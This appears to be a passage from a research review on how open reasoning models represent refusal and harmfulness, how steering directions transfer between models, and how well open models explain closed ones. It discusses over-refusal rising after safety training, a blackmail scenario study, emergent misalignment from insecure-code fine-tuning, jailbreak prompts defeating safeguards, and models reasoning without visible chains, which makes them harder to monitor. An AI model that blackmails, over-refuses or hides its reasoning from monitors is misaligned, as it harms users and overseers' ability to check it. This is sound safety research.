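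In models with weak safety training, including R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe's refusal score rose and then stayed high for most of the chain of thought. It dropped abruptly at the last few tokens, which close the chain and are the same in every response. The drop was larger in deeper layers. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which refuse harmful requests more reliably, showed little or no drop, and sometimes a rise.

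Yin and colleagues conclude that the weaker models tend toward refusal while they reason and then suppress that tendency. They traced the suppression to a few attention heads, mostly in deeper layers. Removing those heads led to fewer harmful answers. Cutting the reasoning short also weakened the suppression and led to more refusals.

However, the high score during reasoning may reflect the harmful topic rather than an intention to refuse. The refusals used to train the probe came from a collection of harmful requests, while the ordinary answers came from everyday conversations, so the probe could separate the two by topic. It would then score highly throughout a chain about a harmful request, whatever the model was going to do. The drop would come where the activations stop reflecting the topic and start reflecting the decision, much as they do in chat models between the end of the request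 and the end of the prompt. Models that refuse reliably would show no drop under either explanation. Training the probe only on harmful requests, some refused and some answered, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, place the drop in the refusal signal at the start of the chain of thought rather than the end. They compared three R1-Distill models with instruction-tuned models from the same families, measuring the signal with refusal directions from the instruction-tuned models. Both kinds of model had fairly similar signals while reading a harmful request. At the first token they generated, the signal stayed high in the instruction-tuned models and fell in the distilled ones. Relative to the average strength of the signal, the gap between the two kinds of model grew by 189% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama pair, 100% for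 the 14-billion Qwen pair and 20% for the 7-billion Qwen pair.

Comparing the models at the first token is a problem because an instruction-tuned model is about to write a refusal there, while a distilled model is about to write "Okay" or "Alright". Yang, Yu and colleagues found that the distilled models usually open this way even when they later refuse, so a low signal at the first token doesn't show that the model has decided to comply.

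The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because one team used a trained probe on the last layer and the other averaged a signal over all layers. Both drops occur at transitions in the model's output, one at the start of the reasoning and the other at its end. Applying both measures to the same reasoning chains would show whether the signal falls twice or each method detects something different.

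The beginning of the reasoning chain affects the outcome, whatever the signal there represents. When Yang, Yu and colleagues made two of the models start their reasoning with a single safety-related word, such as "Safety", both gave far fewer harmful answers. This agrees with the resampling results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

### Detection and safety training

A signal that appears before an unsafe answer could warn a developer in time to stop it. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, trained probes to predict whether a response to a harmful request would be safe. They used two R1-Distill models and three s1.1 models, which learned to reason from 1,000 R1 examples. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence, had the model answer from there, and paired the activation at the cut with a safety label for that answer.

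A probe's F1 score is high only if it finds most of the safe responses and seldom labels an unsafe one as safe. On one benchmark, the probe for s1.1-7B scored 69.1, compared with 52.1 for GPT-4.1-nano reading the text and 27.0 for guessing. In a smaller test with 60 chains of thought, it also did better than GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students. Students who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as length. After 20 sentences of reasoning, the probe could predict whether a response up to 50 sentences later would be safe.

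The probe's advantage was smaller for the R1-Distill models. On R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe had a higher F1 score than the best text classifier (58.0 against 52.4), but the classifier scored higher on a measure that covers every possible threshold (61.1 against 54.2). Some of the probe's F1 lead on that model may therefore come from the thresholds chosen for each monitor.

Harmfulness signals can also screen requests before the model starts reasoning. Zhao, Huang and colleagues built a detector from a chat model's harmfulness signal. In Qwen2, it detected 75% of harmful requests disguised by persuasive language, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. The signal stayed largely intact after fine-tuning that taught the models to accept harmful requests. The detector is therefore a promising safeguard for open models, which anyone can retrain, but only if the people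 running the model leave it in place.

Several teams have used these signals to make models safer:

- Yin's team selected training examples by how far the refusal score falls. If it drops from 0.9 during the reasoning to 0.2 at the end, the example scores 0.7 and is worth training on. A fall from 0.9 to 0.85 scores only 0.05.
- Yang, Yu and colleagues trained one artificial token on 1,000 examples and placed it at the end of every prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged.
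- Zhou, Zhao and colleagues added two goals to ordinary safety training. One strengthens safety information in the activations before the sentence that signals the outcome. The other hides the original request while the model learns to write that sentence, so it has to rely on its own restatement.

All three teams tested R1-Distill-Llama-8B, though with different judges and, in one case, a different benchmark.

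| Method | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with the largest drop (Yin) | 32.0% | 5.0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| One trained token (Yang, Yu) | 37.3% | 2.2% | 5.2% | 11.6% |
| Two added training goals (Zhou, Zhao) | 26.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.8% |

Over-refusal, or rejecting harmless requests that look dangerous, rose wherever the teams measured it. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the trained token raised it from 13.2% to 37.2%. Safety training can easily teach a model to react to alarming words, so a fall in harmful answers doesn't by itself show that the model judges requests better.

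The results also don't show how much each signal contributed. Yin's team trained on 700 of 40,000 examples and nearly matched the result of training on all of them, but their main comparison doesn't include 700 random examples. In Zhou, Zhao and colleagues' experiment, ordinary safety training reduced harmful answers from 26.5% to 0.6% before they added their two goals. The goals made more difference on a wider set of six tests that included disguised requests, where the average fell from 49.5% to 23.2% with ordinary training and to 16.3% with the two goals added.

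The trained-token study includes the clearest test of whether position matters. When Yang, Yu and colleagues trained a token in the same way but put it at the beginning of the prompt, harmful answers became slightly more common than with no token. The token protected the model only when placed where the reasoning begins. Even there it was less effective against prompts designed to defeat safeguards, which the team suspects work earlier, by changing whether the model recognises the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026), a safety-training method for chat models, addresses another weakness by tying the harmfulness and refusal directions together, which makes a model more likely to refuse when it recognises harm.

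## Replication and transfer between open model families

A finding from one distilled model may apply to reasoning models in general or only to that model and its relatives. Researchers can test this by repeating the experiment in another model, using a learned map to carry a direction from one model's activations into another's, or giving one model's chain of thought to a second model and checking whether the second model reaches the same answer. For the main findings about reasoning models, almost all the evidence comes from repeating experiments in other models.

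| Finding | Where researchers found it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| A direction controls backtracking or reflection | R1-Distill (Qwen and Llama), QwQ-32B, Qwen3, Olmo 3 | A method that worked in QwQ-32B did little in Qwen3-8B |
| Confidence suppresses backtracking | Olmo 3, Qwen3-32B, R1-Distill-Qwen | Unsteered confidence didn't track stopping in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
| Probes can read whether an intermediate answer is right | R1-Distill, QwQ-32B | QwQ's probe transferred poorly between two mathematics tests |
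| Planning and doubt influence the answer more than calculation | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Same teacher, same ten problems |
| Most reflection repeats the previous answer | Eight models, including R1 and gpt-oss-20b | Mathematics only |
| A few vectors recover most of the gain from reinforcement learning | Open-Reasoner-Zero, Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1 | Only about 20% in QwQ-32B |
| Reinforcement learning leaves many stored weights unchanged | DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and Gemma models | Rounding explains much of it |
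| The first sentences largely settle whether the model refuses | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | More gradual in gpt-oss-20b |
| Self-verification depends on a few attention heads | One Qwen2.5-3B model trained on one task | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B recovered after losing 351 heads |

Most of the findings about behaviour come at least partly from the R1-Distill models. When a Llama model and a Qwen model from that set behave alike, both may be reproducing what they learned from R1. In other comparisons, a shared base model could explain the similarity, since many of the models in the table are derived from Qwen2.5.

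In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo show how much the teacher can matter. They measured how direct the residual stream's path was through each chain of thought by dividing the distance between its start and end by the length of the path. A two-dimensional stream that moved from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and then to (3, 4) would end 5 units from its start after travelling 7, a directness of 0.71. Longer chains are automatically less direct, so they corrected for length.

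On programming problems, harder problems then tended to have more direct paths in all six reasoning models (median correlation 0.41), but not in the matched ordinary models (−0.04). The six were four R1-Distill models, QwQ-32B and Phi-4-Reasoning, which learned from OpenAI's o3-mini, so the finding held across three ways of training.

A follow-up analysis did not replicate across all the models. The team estimated how much of the link between difficulty and directness went together with changes of strategy in the text. The estimates were 71% to 145% for the R1-Distill models, but 28% for QwQ-32B and 30% for Phi-4-Reasoning, neither clearly different from zero. (Estimates can exceed 100% when other influences work in the opposite direction.) The four R1-Distill models, which include both Llama and Qwen models, gave matching results, so testing them alone would not have shown that the pattern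 might be peculiar to models distilled from R1.

Experiments can also change when researchers repeat them on another model. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes probes that predict how a model will continue after someone alters one of its reasoning steps. The probes were about 5 points less accurate in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B than in a Gemma model, and the paper presents this as a successful replication. But in the distilled model, the researchers altered numbered steps in the response, after the chain of thought had ended, so the result provides little evidence about the chain itself.

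A result may hold for some questions and not others, even within one model. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted their commitment direction in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the probability of a backtracking word rose by 29 to 43 percentage points on four sets of questions but fell by 5 points on GSM8K.

### Carrying a direction through a map

Researchers usually can't add one model's steering vector to another model, because the two residual streams may differ in width and don't store the same information in the same dimensions. Close relatives are an exception. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering vectors from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B also raised accuracy in DeepScaleR-1.5B and Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B. Both models were made by training R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B further with reinforcement learning, so the vectors still worked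 after that training, but this doesn't show that they would work in another family.

When the models are less closely related, researchers run both on the same prompts and fit a map that predicts the target model's activations from the source model's. The map often multiplies the source activation by a matrix and adds a constant, both fit by ridge regression, which penalizes large matrix entries. Multiplying a direction from the source model by the same matrix gives its counterpart in the target.

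Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, did this for all 110 ordered pairs of 11 instruction-tuned models. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families and had 1 to 72 billion parameters. The team built a refusal direction in each source model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They then used the mapped version to make the target refuse harmless requests, and compared it with the target's own refusal direction:

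recovery = (refusal rate with carried direction − rate without steering) ÷ (rate with own direction − rate without steering)

At one steering strength, for example, the targets refused an average of 2% of harmless requests without steering, 66% with their own directions and 45% with carried ones. The carried directions therefore produced 67% (43 ÷ 64) of the increase in refusals that the targets' own directions did. The main results use a separate strength for each target, the weakest of five at which its own direction made it refuse at least half of the requests.

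The team also transferred a direction used to score the options in multiple-choice questions by how likely they are to be correct. Here, recovery compares the gains in accuracy over the model's usual way of scoring options, so a negative figure means the transferred direction was less accurate than the usual scoring.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correctness, ARC (science) | Correctness, TruthfulQA (misconceptions) |
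|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K only | 2% | −66% | 15% |
| Ordinary questions from nine datasets | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| Ordinary questions, plus similar task prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% |
| Ordinary questions, plus unlabelled task prompts | **102%** | 88% | 98% |
| No map: random direction in the target | 1% | −150% | −6% |

The refusal figures cover 100 pairs, because Mistral-7B refused too few harmful requests to serve as a target. Just 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts brought refusal recovery to about 102%. Model family and size made little difference to refusal recovery once the map included such prompts. A direction from the 1-billion-parameter Llama model steered the 70-billion-parameter one about as well as the larger model's own direction did.

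### What the map's data cover

Armstrong and colleagues attribute these differences to coverage, which is how much the prompts used to fit the map vary along the direction being transferred. Suppose the source model's residual stream has two entries, and the prompts vary a lot in the first but not at all in the second. The fitted map can match the first entry to its counterpart in the target, but it treats the second as zero because the prompts provide no information about it. Only the (0.6, 0) part of a refusal direction (0.6, 0.8) would transfer, giving a coverage score of about 0.6. Adding prompts that differ in the second entry would raise the score towards 1.

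How well the fitting text covers a test depends on the text's form as well as its subject. The ordinary questions used to fit the map included 600 from ARC, yet the map recovered only 16% of the gain on ARC. The correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a proposed answer, but the map was fitted only on questions.

For refusal, average coverage was 0.88 with ordinary questions and 0.995 with the harmful and harmless prompts added. Runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%. But the low coverage values probably come mostly from the GSM8K map. Among pairs whose maps used only the ordinary questions, coverage had almost no correlation with recovery (−0.05). Researchers can therefore use coverage to detect a poor choice of prompts, but not to identify which models correspond well.

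The rise from 54% to 102% is also weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems. Fitting the map on harmful and harmless prompts uses the target's activations for both, and the average difference between those activations is essentially the target's refusal direction. The map might therefore reproduce that direction from any source model that clearly separates the two kinds of prompt. A direction built in the target from the same unlabelled prompts, sorted by category, did about as well as the one carried over by the map, at 100%.

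Armstrong's team sent random source directions only through the map fitted on ordinary questions, so this control doesn't address the problem. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), which transfers refusal directions between different architectures, shows why this matters. Its maps were biased towards the target's refusal direction, and even a random source direction could end up with a cosine similarity of 0.515 to it.

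The 54% recovery is better evidence that the models share something, because that map was fitted without harmful instructions and random directions sent through it recovered nothing. Adding task prompts also seems to help less over the full range of steering strengths, where it raised recovery from 67% to 95% in a single run.

### Contrary results

In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four small models on insecure code, after which they often put code into answers to unrelated questions. Subtracting a model's own direction for this behavior reduced the number of affected answers by 21 to 51 out of 115, while random vectors of the same size did almost nothing in most of the models. Directions mapped from one model to another had large effects but were no better than random ones.

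Directions mapped from another model reduced the number by 13 to 46 in six of the 12 pairs. But this time random or perpendicular vectors of the same size had similar effects. One possible reason is that mapping produced larger vectors, which could disrupt the text regardless of their direction. Syed also fitted each map on only 115 prompts.

*Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, reports a different failure. They mapped activations between 20 pairs of models. Maps fitted on TruthfulQA had an average R² of −3.83 on GSM8K, far worse than always predicting the average activation, and maps fitted on GSM8K averaged −1.73 on TruthfulQA. The researchers concluded that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy separate parts of activation space.

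A simpler explanation is that the models do correspond on both kinds of question, but a linear map can't extrapolate to text unlike anything in the data it was fitted on. In the later study, one map fitted on all nine datasets predicted activations almost as well as nine specialised maps (an average R² of 0.47 against 0.48), but a map fitted on only eight datasets failed on the ninth, with an R² of −0.62.

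The later study also cites Agarwal, who found that carried directions worked for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters and less well in smaller ones. Armstrong's two smallest targets recovered 97% and 102%, so small size alone doesn't prevent transfer. According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), carried directions in Agarwal's experiment had the desired effect 71.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the target models' own directions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

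Other studies support transfer. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* reports that vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors worked across Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred whole sparse autoencoders between models of different sizes. Starting a large model's autoencoder from a small model's could halve the compute needed to train it, which would be useful for a model as big as R1.

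Gjølbye and colleagues tested transfer from a reasoning model, which neither Syed nor Armstrong's group used, and the transfer failed. They took directions for six behaviours, including self-correction and verification, from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and mapped them into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by matching similar activations. Five of the six directions had almost no correlation with how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed the corresponding behaviour, and steering with four of the directions had no consistent effect.

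They conclude that behaviour directions don't work in other models, but testing one pair of models with one kind of map is weak evidence for that. The target was also not a reasoning model, so it may rarely show some of these behaviours. A stronger test would fit a ridge map on chains of thought from two reasoning models with different teachers. If coverage matters as much as Armstrong's results suggest, a map fitted on short questions would probably fail to transfer a backtracking direction, because those questions contain nothing like backtracking.

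### Similar activations and different processing

Researchers can also compare activations without fitting a map. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 problems to 16 instruction-tuned models from eight families, again none of them reasoning models. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same problems relative to one another. CKA is 1 if the arrangements match after rotation and uniform scaling, and 0 if they are unrelated.

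Suppose each model had only one entry in its residual stream, and three problems had the values −1, 0 and 1 in model A. If their values in model B are −2, 0 and 2, the CKA is 1, because the arrangement is the same at twice the scale. If their values in model C are 1, −2 and 1, the CKA is 0. The first and third problems, which are furthest apart in model A, have the same value in model C.

Usama and Chang compared models' activations at the last token of the prompt using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar two sets of representations are. They divided each model's layers at what they call the decision, the first point where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 in the layers before the decision and 0.274 after it. They infer that models encode a problem in similar ways but then process it differently,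 so findings about late reasoning circuits probably won't transfer.

This conflicts with the mapping results less directly than it seems to. CKA depends most on the largest differences between activations, so a single refusal direction can match between models even when the overall arrangements of their activations don't. A ridge map can also stretch some directions and shrink others, which changes CKA without preventing transfer.

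The two papers largely agree on correctness. Usama and Chang's probes were 66% accurate when transferred between models, about three points better than always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probes relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. Armstrong's team decoded correctness across models more successfully, but they never steered with it, and their causal evidence is only for refusal.

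The similarity measurements conflict. For many of the same models, Armstrong's team found an average CKA of 0.84 to 0.87 between a quarter and nine-tenths of the way through the network, and 0.76 at the final layer. Different prompts could explain part of the gap, but Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers elsewhere in their paper, which is hard to reconcile with their figure of 0.274. Their dividing line is also questionable, because a probe may detect correctness at a layer long before or long after the model's answer is fixed.

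High similarity is also weak evidence that models have learned the same things. Usama and Chang found a higher CKA between untrained models (0.864) than between trained ones (0.612), so much of the similarity may come from the transformer design. Armstrong's team showed that CKA falls almost to zero when they shuffle the prompts, which rules out chance but not the effect of a shared design.

The models' representations were more alike on science problems that most of the models got wrong than on those that most got right. On the math problems in GSM8K, the pattern reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways. If so, agreement between reasoning models on mathematics, the subject of most experiments on them, may overstate how alike they are on other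 subjects.

### Borrowed chains of thought

Any language model can read another model's chain of thought, so transferring one requires no mapping between the models. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, tested whether one reasoning model's chain of thought leads others to the same answer. They used five models: Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, OpenThinker-7B, gpt-oss-20b, QwQ-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B. At least three of these are derived from Qwen models, and only gpt-oss-20b, from OpenAI, is clearly from outside the Qwen family.

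The team took each model's chain of thought for 100 medical calculations and had OpenAI's o4-mini delete any sentence that stated the answer. They then put the rest between another model's thinking markers and had that model answer immediately. Sharing a chain raised the rate at which two models gave the same answer from 25% to as much as 66%. In a second test, where the models had to work out the rule connecting five inputs and outputs, sharing a chain raised the similarity score for how they worded the rule from 54% to 62%.

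Agreement often rose because the models made the same mistake. The next table shows accuracy on the medical calculations with two of the borrowed chains.

| Model answering | No chain | Its own chain | QwQ-32B's chain | Nemotron-1.5B's chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B | 10% | 14% | 34% | 14% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 18% | 24% | 37% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45% | 43% | 39% | 24% |
| QwQ-32B | 36% | 38% | 38% | 30% |
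| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 38% | 41% | 37% | 34% |

Chains from one model family could raise or lower accuracy in another. QwQ's chain more than doubled the smallest model's accuracy, while the smallest model's chain nearly halved gpt-oss-20b's. The models' own chains helped little, raising average accuracy only from 29% to 32%. A chain can evidently determine which answer a model gives without improving that answer.

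Deleting the stated answer leaves the intermediate results in place, so the receiving model may only have to finish the last step of a calculation. The deletions also lowered some scores, such as Nemotron's, which fell from 39% with the full text of gpt-oss-20b's chains to 26%. High agreement may therefore show only that models can follow the same written calculation, not that they reason in the same way.

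The receiving model also could not continue reasoning after the borrowed chain. This gives the chain far more control than the single sentences that Macar and colleagues inserted in their blackmail scenario, where the model could keep reasoning afterward.

After reinforcement learning, a model's reasoning chains led other models to agree with one another more often, but didn't always make their answers more accurate. Pal and colleagues trained two small models on the medical calculations with GRPO and gave their chains to the same five models. With chains from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, agreement among the five rose from 11% to 39%, but their average accuracy stayed at about 30%. With chains from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, agreement rose from 25% to 46% and accuracy from 25% to 44%. Training had also improved the Llama model's own accuracy far more, from 12% to 45%, compared with 11% to 18% for the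 distilled model.

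## What open models can show about closed ones

The transfer studies compared models with public weights, so researchers could examine the internals of both. When one model is closed, outsiders can only study the open one as a proxy and hope that the findings carry over. They can't fit the maps used to transfer refusal directions between models, because fitting them requires the target model's activations.

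A company's programming interface (API) returns text and, at best, the log-probabilities of a few likely tokens. These log-probabilities still allow a limited comparison with open models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta, 2026) uses them to compare eleven models: four Llama models, four Qwen2.5 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Its main test is BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each about a short passage.

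### Agreement on answers and on evidence

For each question, the team calculated how strongly a model favoured one answer:

log-odds = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A model that gives "yes" a probability of 88% and "no" 12% has log-odds of about 2. Log-odds are zero when the two answers are equally likely and negative when "no" is more likely. Prediction fidelity is the r² between two models' log-odds across all the questions. It is 1 if a straight line converts one model's values exactly into the other's, and 0 if the values have no linear relationship.

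The second measure, attribution fidelity, concerns the evidence behind an answer. The team deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the effect:

attribution = log-odds with the sentence − log-odds without it

They then calculated r² between two models' attributions across all 27,516 deletions. In the invented example below, an open and a closed model both start with log-odds of 2, so they give the same answer with the same confidence.

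| Sentence deleted | Open model: new log-odds | Open model: attribution | Closed model: new log-odds | Closed model: attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The open model relies most on the first sentence, while the closed model relies only on the second. The r² between their attributions is zero, so an explanation based on the open model would be wrong for the closed one.

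Across the open-closed pairs, the median was 0.669 for predictions and 0.404 for attributions. Individual pairs varied widely, from 0.097 to 0.845 for predictions and from 0.031 to 0.555 for attributions. For comparison, shuffled attributions gave 0.175, and repeated measurements agreed at 0.913 or higher. The models therefore share some, but far from all, of their reliance on particular sentences.

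Pooling questions whose answer is yes with questions whose answer is no explains part of the gap between the two medians. Suppose an open model has log-odds of 3, 2 and 1 on three questions whose answer is yes, and −1, −2 and −3 on three whose answer is no. A closed model has 2, 3 and 2, then −2, −3 and −2. Across all six questions r² is 0.82 because both models favor the right answer each time, but within each group of three it is zero.

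Chlenski and colleagues found the same effect in their data. Across all pairs of models, median prediction fidelity fell from 0.718 on the full set of questions to 0.498 on those whose answer was yes and 0.407 on those whose answer was no. Attribution fidelity stayed close to 0.43 in both groups. Among questions that both models answered correctly, attributions agreed more than predictions did (0.559 against 0.214 for yes, 0.508 against 0.197 for no). Selecting those questions narrows the range of log-odds, which by itself lowers r², so the reversal is less striking than it looks, but it still means that "same answers, different reasons" is too simple a summary.

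In at least one experiment, the team also counts models with public weights as "closed." They ran five of the open models themselves and used the larger Llama models through hosting services. They report six closed targets in that experiment, a number they can reach only by including three Llama models. If the main comparison uses the same grouping, some of its "open-closed" agreement is between a small Llama model and a large one.

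When the team deleted single words instead of sentences, median attribution fidelity across all pairs dropped from 0.451 to 0.168, while prediction fidelity was unchanged. Attributions also usually agreed less than predictions on three other sets of tasks, which covered logical inference, pronouns and reading comprehension.

### Why attention patterns predicted almost nothing

The team measured how much attention each part of the prompt received in the five models they ran themselves. Attention averaged across heads was very similar between models, with a median r² of 0.904. Even Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose answers matched the other models' poorly, attended to the same text as the larger Qwen models.

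Attention in an open model explained almost none of the variation in a closed model's attributions, so these attention patterns alone don't show that the models worked in the same way. The median r² was between 0.001 and 0.004, depending on how the team combined the heads and layers. Attention predicted attributions in other open models about as poorly (0.003 to 0.005).

Attention measures how much a token draws on earlier text, not how that text changes the answer. The log-odds depend on the final activation's position along the direction that separates "yes" from "no". Suppose the activation has two entries and only the second affects the answer. If deleting a sentence shifts the activation by (4, 0), the shift is large but the attribution is zero. A smaller shift of (0.5, 1) changes the log-odds by 1.

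The size of these shifts correlated strongly across the real models (median r² of 0.843), but their component along the answer direction correlated much less (0.201). A sentence that disturbs one model's activations will probably disturb another's, but it may shift the two models' answers by different amounts or in opposite directions.

The comparison may also underrate attention. Attention is never negative, whereas an attribution is negative whenever deleting a sentence makes "yes" more likely. If heavily attended sentences could have large effects in either direction, a linear fit would miss that relationship. The prompts also contain instructions and the question, which can attract attention without supporting either answer. When the team restricted a related test to sentences in the passage, the size of the activation shift in one model explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of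 another's attributions, up from 10.8%. The results for attention might improve under the same restriction.

Combining all the heads can hide a few that matter, such as the three that Lee and colleagues found in their countdown model. The result is therefore evidence against using overall attention as an explanation, but it provides little evidence about individual heads. It is still consistent with the weak correlation that Bogdan and colleagues found between receiver-head scores and resampling.

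### When an open model is a good guide

An open model can predict a closed model's behaviour much better on some questions than on others, and it can help identify those questions. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B to predict which sentence in a passage would affect GPT-4o most. They ranked the questions by how strongly one sentence supported Qwen's answer. In the top third, Qwen's most influential sentence was also GPT-4o's 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the rest.

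In that top third, chance would give 29%, and choosing the sentence by its word overlap gave 63%. Much of the success therefore comes from passages where the relevant sentence is easy to spot, though the open model still adds 19 points. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify good cases, which matters in practice because confidence is the most obvious thing to check.

In all these tasks, the model chooses from a few fixed answers, because log-odds have no simple equivalent for open-ended writing. The measurements also involve no long chain of thought. The team had to exclude Claude and the GPT-5 family, the models whose reasoning outsiders most want to explain, because their APIs return no log-probabilities.

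Researchers could approximate the test for those models by asking each question 100 times with a sentence and 100 times without it, then comparing the share of "yes" answers. Near an even split, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so small effects would need many more samples. Even a perfect match between two models would show only that they depend on the same evidence, which they could still process with different features or heads.

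### Undisclosed training, scale and tools

Many explanations for disagreement between open models depend on knowing how developers trained them. Because DeepSeek disclosed which models it distilled, we can ask whether early refusal decisions come from distillation. An outsider studying a closed model may not know which training differences to suspect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about one page on data and training, compared with nearly thirty on how well the model can be monitored.

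Open models don't provide a complete record either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases, none of which includes the full data recipe. Lambert's lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) separates open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Olmo is open source in this sense, so researchers can trace its behaviour back to its training text, but they still can't check whether a closed model was trained on anything similar.

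Closed models may also differ in architecture. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), a post by draganover, cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs some of its layers several times for each token. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) treats this as a rumour. If it is true, findings about a particular layer in an open model would have no obvious counterpart in GPT-6 Astra, because the same layer could do different work on each pass.

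Most experiments on the internals of open reasoning models used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, far fewer than R1 has. In Lee and colleagues' tests of self-verification, the larger model recovered from much heavier damage than the smaller one, so a small model's circuit may be a poor guide even to a larger open model. The work on the full R1 by Goodfire and by Boppana and colleagues is therefore more useful for understanding closed models than another study of a small distilled model.

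The studied models also usually receive a problem, write a chain of thought and answer without using other software. Commercial models increasingly work through a harness, software that lets them run programs or control a computer and returns the results to them. Raschka notes that developers typically train a model with one main harness in mind, and points to reports that OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Macs for reinforcement learning on computer use.

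With a tool, a model can check its arithmetic by running the calculation instead of writing "Wait" and repeating it. The result enters the context as text that the model did not write. A backtracking direction might still matter in this setting, but its effect on accuracy could be very different, and studies of mathematics without tools don't measure that effect.

### Hidden reasoning and work done without it

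Resampling needs the original chain of thought, which outsiders often can't get. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares how much of their models' reasoning companies showed as of May 2026. OpenAI provided summaries and a token count, but not the chain itself. Anthropic provided the full text, a summary or nothing, depending on the model and settings, and omitted the text by default for its Fable and Mythos models.

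A summary can't substitute for the chain of thought in these experiments. Another model may have written the summary, and sentences from another model tended to have less effect in Macar and colleagues' experiments. The summary's sentences may not appear in the original, and one sentence may condense hundreds of tokens. Replacing a sentence in the summary would also leave the hidden reasoning that produced the answer unchanged.

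An experiment with images illustrates how hidden reasoning can mislead a comparison. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) asked models to reason in writing before saying which of two overlapping shapes was in front. Zhang then kept the written reasoning, without its conclusion, and replaced the picture with one that had the shapes in the opposite order. A model that still used the picture should have changed its answer.

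Seven open models mostly followed the text they had already written. Swapping the picture shifted their answers by only 2.0 to 8.9 points on a scale where 100 means the answer fully follows the picture. When the same models answered without writing anything first, the shift was as large as 76.5 points. The open models' reliance on their own text did not generalise to three closed models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which followed the new picture when it contradicted a correct description they had written earlier.

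The contrast may have more to do with whether a model could reason again before answering than with whether its weights are public. The open models had to answer immediately after their text, while Claude and GPT-6 Astra could reason first. In one example, Claude used 196 hidden reasoning tokens before overriding its description. Gemini doesn't report a count. Three other models available through APIs, Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4, followed their text like the open models, and Zhang had turned their reasoning off. A fairer comparison would let an open reasoning model think again after the swap. Pal and colleagues' experiment with borrowed chains has the same limitation.

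Models can also now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests of this by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). With no written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous limit among the models tested was about 6 minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the work, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Both times estimate how hard the problems are, not how long the model took.

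Better pretraining seems to be one cause. Researchers measure pretraining progress by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity before further training were better at reasoning without a chain of thought. Some changes to the architecture also helped.

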